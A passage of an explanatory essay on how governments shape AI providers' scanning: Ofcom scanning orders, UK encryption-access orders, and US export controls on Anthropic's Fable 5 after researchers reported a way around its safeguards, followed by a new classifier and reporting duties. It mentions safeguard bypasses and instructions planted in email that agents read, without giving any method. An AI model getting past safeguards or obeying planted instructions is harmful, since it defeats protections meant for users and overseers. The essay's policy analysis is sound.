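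Before issuing an order under the Act, Ofcom must get a report from a qualified expert, warn the company and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy approved by a minister, on which Ofcom began consulting in December 2024. During the bill's last stages in 2023, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible. Critics took this as an admission that no method yet existed for scanning encrypted messages.

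The power applies to services where users can encounter one another's content, and to search services. An agent that works alone on one person's inbox doesn't fit the first category well, but one that searches many websites may count as a search service. As with the European proposal, the email company is a more likely target.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can also issue secret orders requiring companies to maintain the ability to hand over readable data. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had used this power to demand access to encrypted iCloud backups. Later that month, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new British users. A provider that runs its agent and scanner on sealed hardware could face similar pressure to change that design.

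### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

The US government has influenced an AI company's scanner without a law on scanning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls on both. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. It couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

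According to Anthropic, the order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in that report. Anthropic regarded the technique as a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a classifier to block what the report described, "working closely with the government".

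Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the new safeguards as approved by the US.

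These accounts show that the government stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to many customers, took part in the work on a new classifier, and lifted the restriction once the classifier was ready. None of them quotes an order to build it. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to cooperate, whatever it thought of the technical case, and it accepted that the classifier would wrongly flag more coding work.

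The classifier screened for hacking requests, not planted instructions. But Anthropic's misuse checks cover everything Fable 5 reads, so a change made to satisfy the government could affect what happens when an agent opens someone else's email.

The public-safety argument for intervening was serious. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. A government that learns of a way past the safeguards can't wait years for legislation. The objection is that export controls are a crude way to design a classifier. The public could not comment on what the classifier would target or how many harmless requests it would flag, and no court reviewed either.

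The episode also makes it harder to tell voluntary scanning from compulsory scanning, a distinction on which the American search cases depend. If the classifier's results led to a prosecution, the defence could argue that Anthropic had added the classifier under government pressure and was acting as the government's agent. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic already ran such classifiers and had its own reasons to improve them. The defence's argument would be even weaker for an injection scanner that a provider had installed without government involvement.

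### Duties to report

As part of its agreement to work more closely with the government, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and give them its threat reports before publication. It also wants lawmakers to make such commitments mandatory for all leading developers.

The wording of such rules would determine whether they covered user content. An official who needs to understand a new attack can usually work with a description of the technique and a sample with the names removed. A duty to report "misuse patterns" could require providers to hand over lists of accounts, unless the law ruled that out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law targets dangerous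 models rather than ordinary users, but explaining an incident might require a company to describe what a user did.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers certain features of its Claude app.

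Under these duties, a company that chooses to scan its customers' messages may have to report things it would not otherwise have known about. An injection scanner should rarely lead to such reports if only software reads its flags. But if a reviewer opened a flagged email to check for planted instructions and found a credible threat to kill someone, the provider might have to inform the police, even if the scanner's only purpose was to protect the user's agent.
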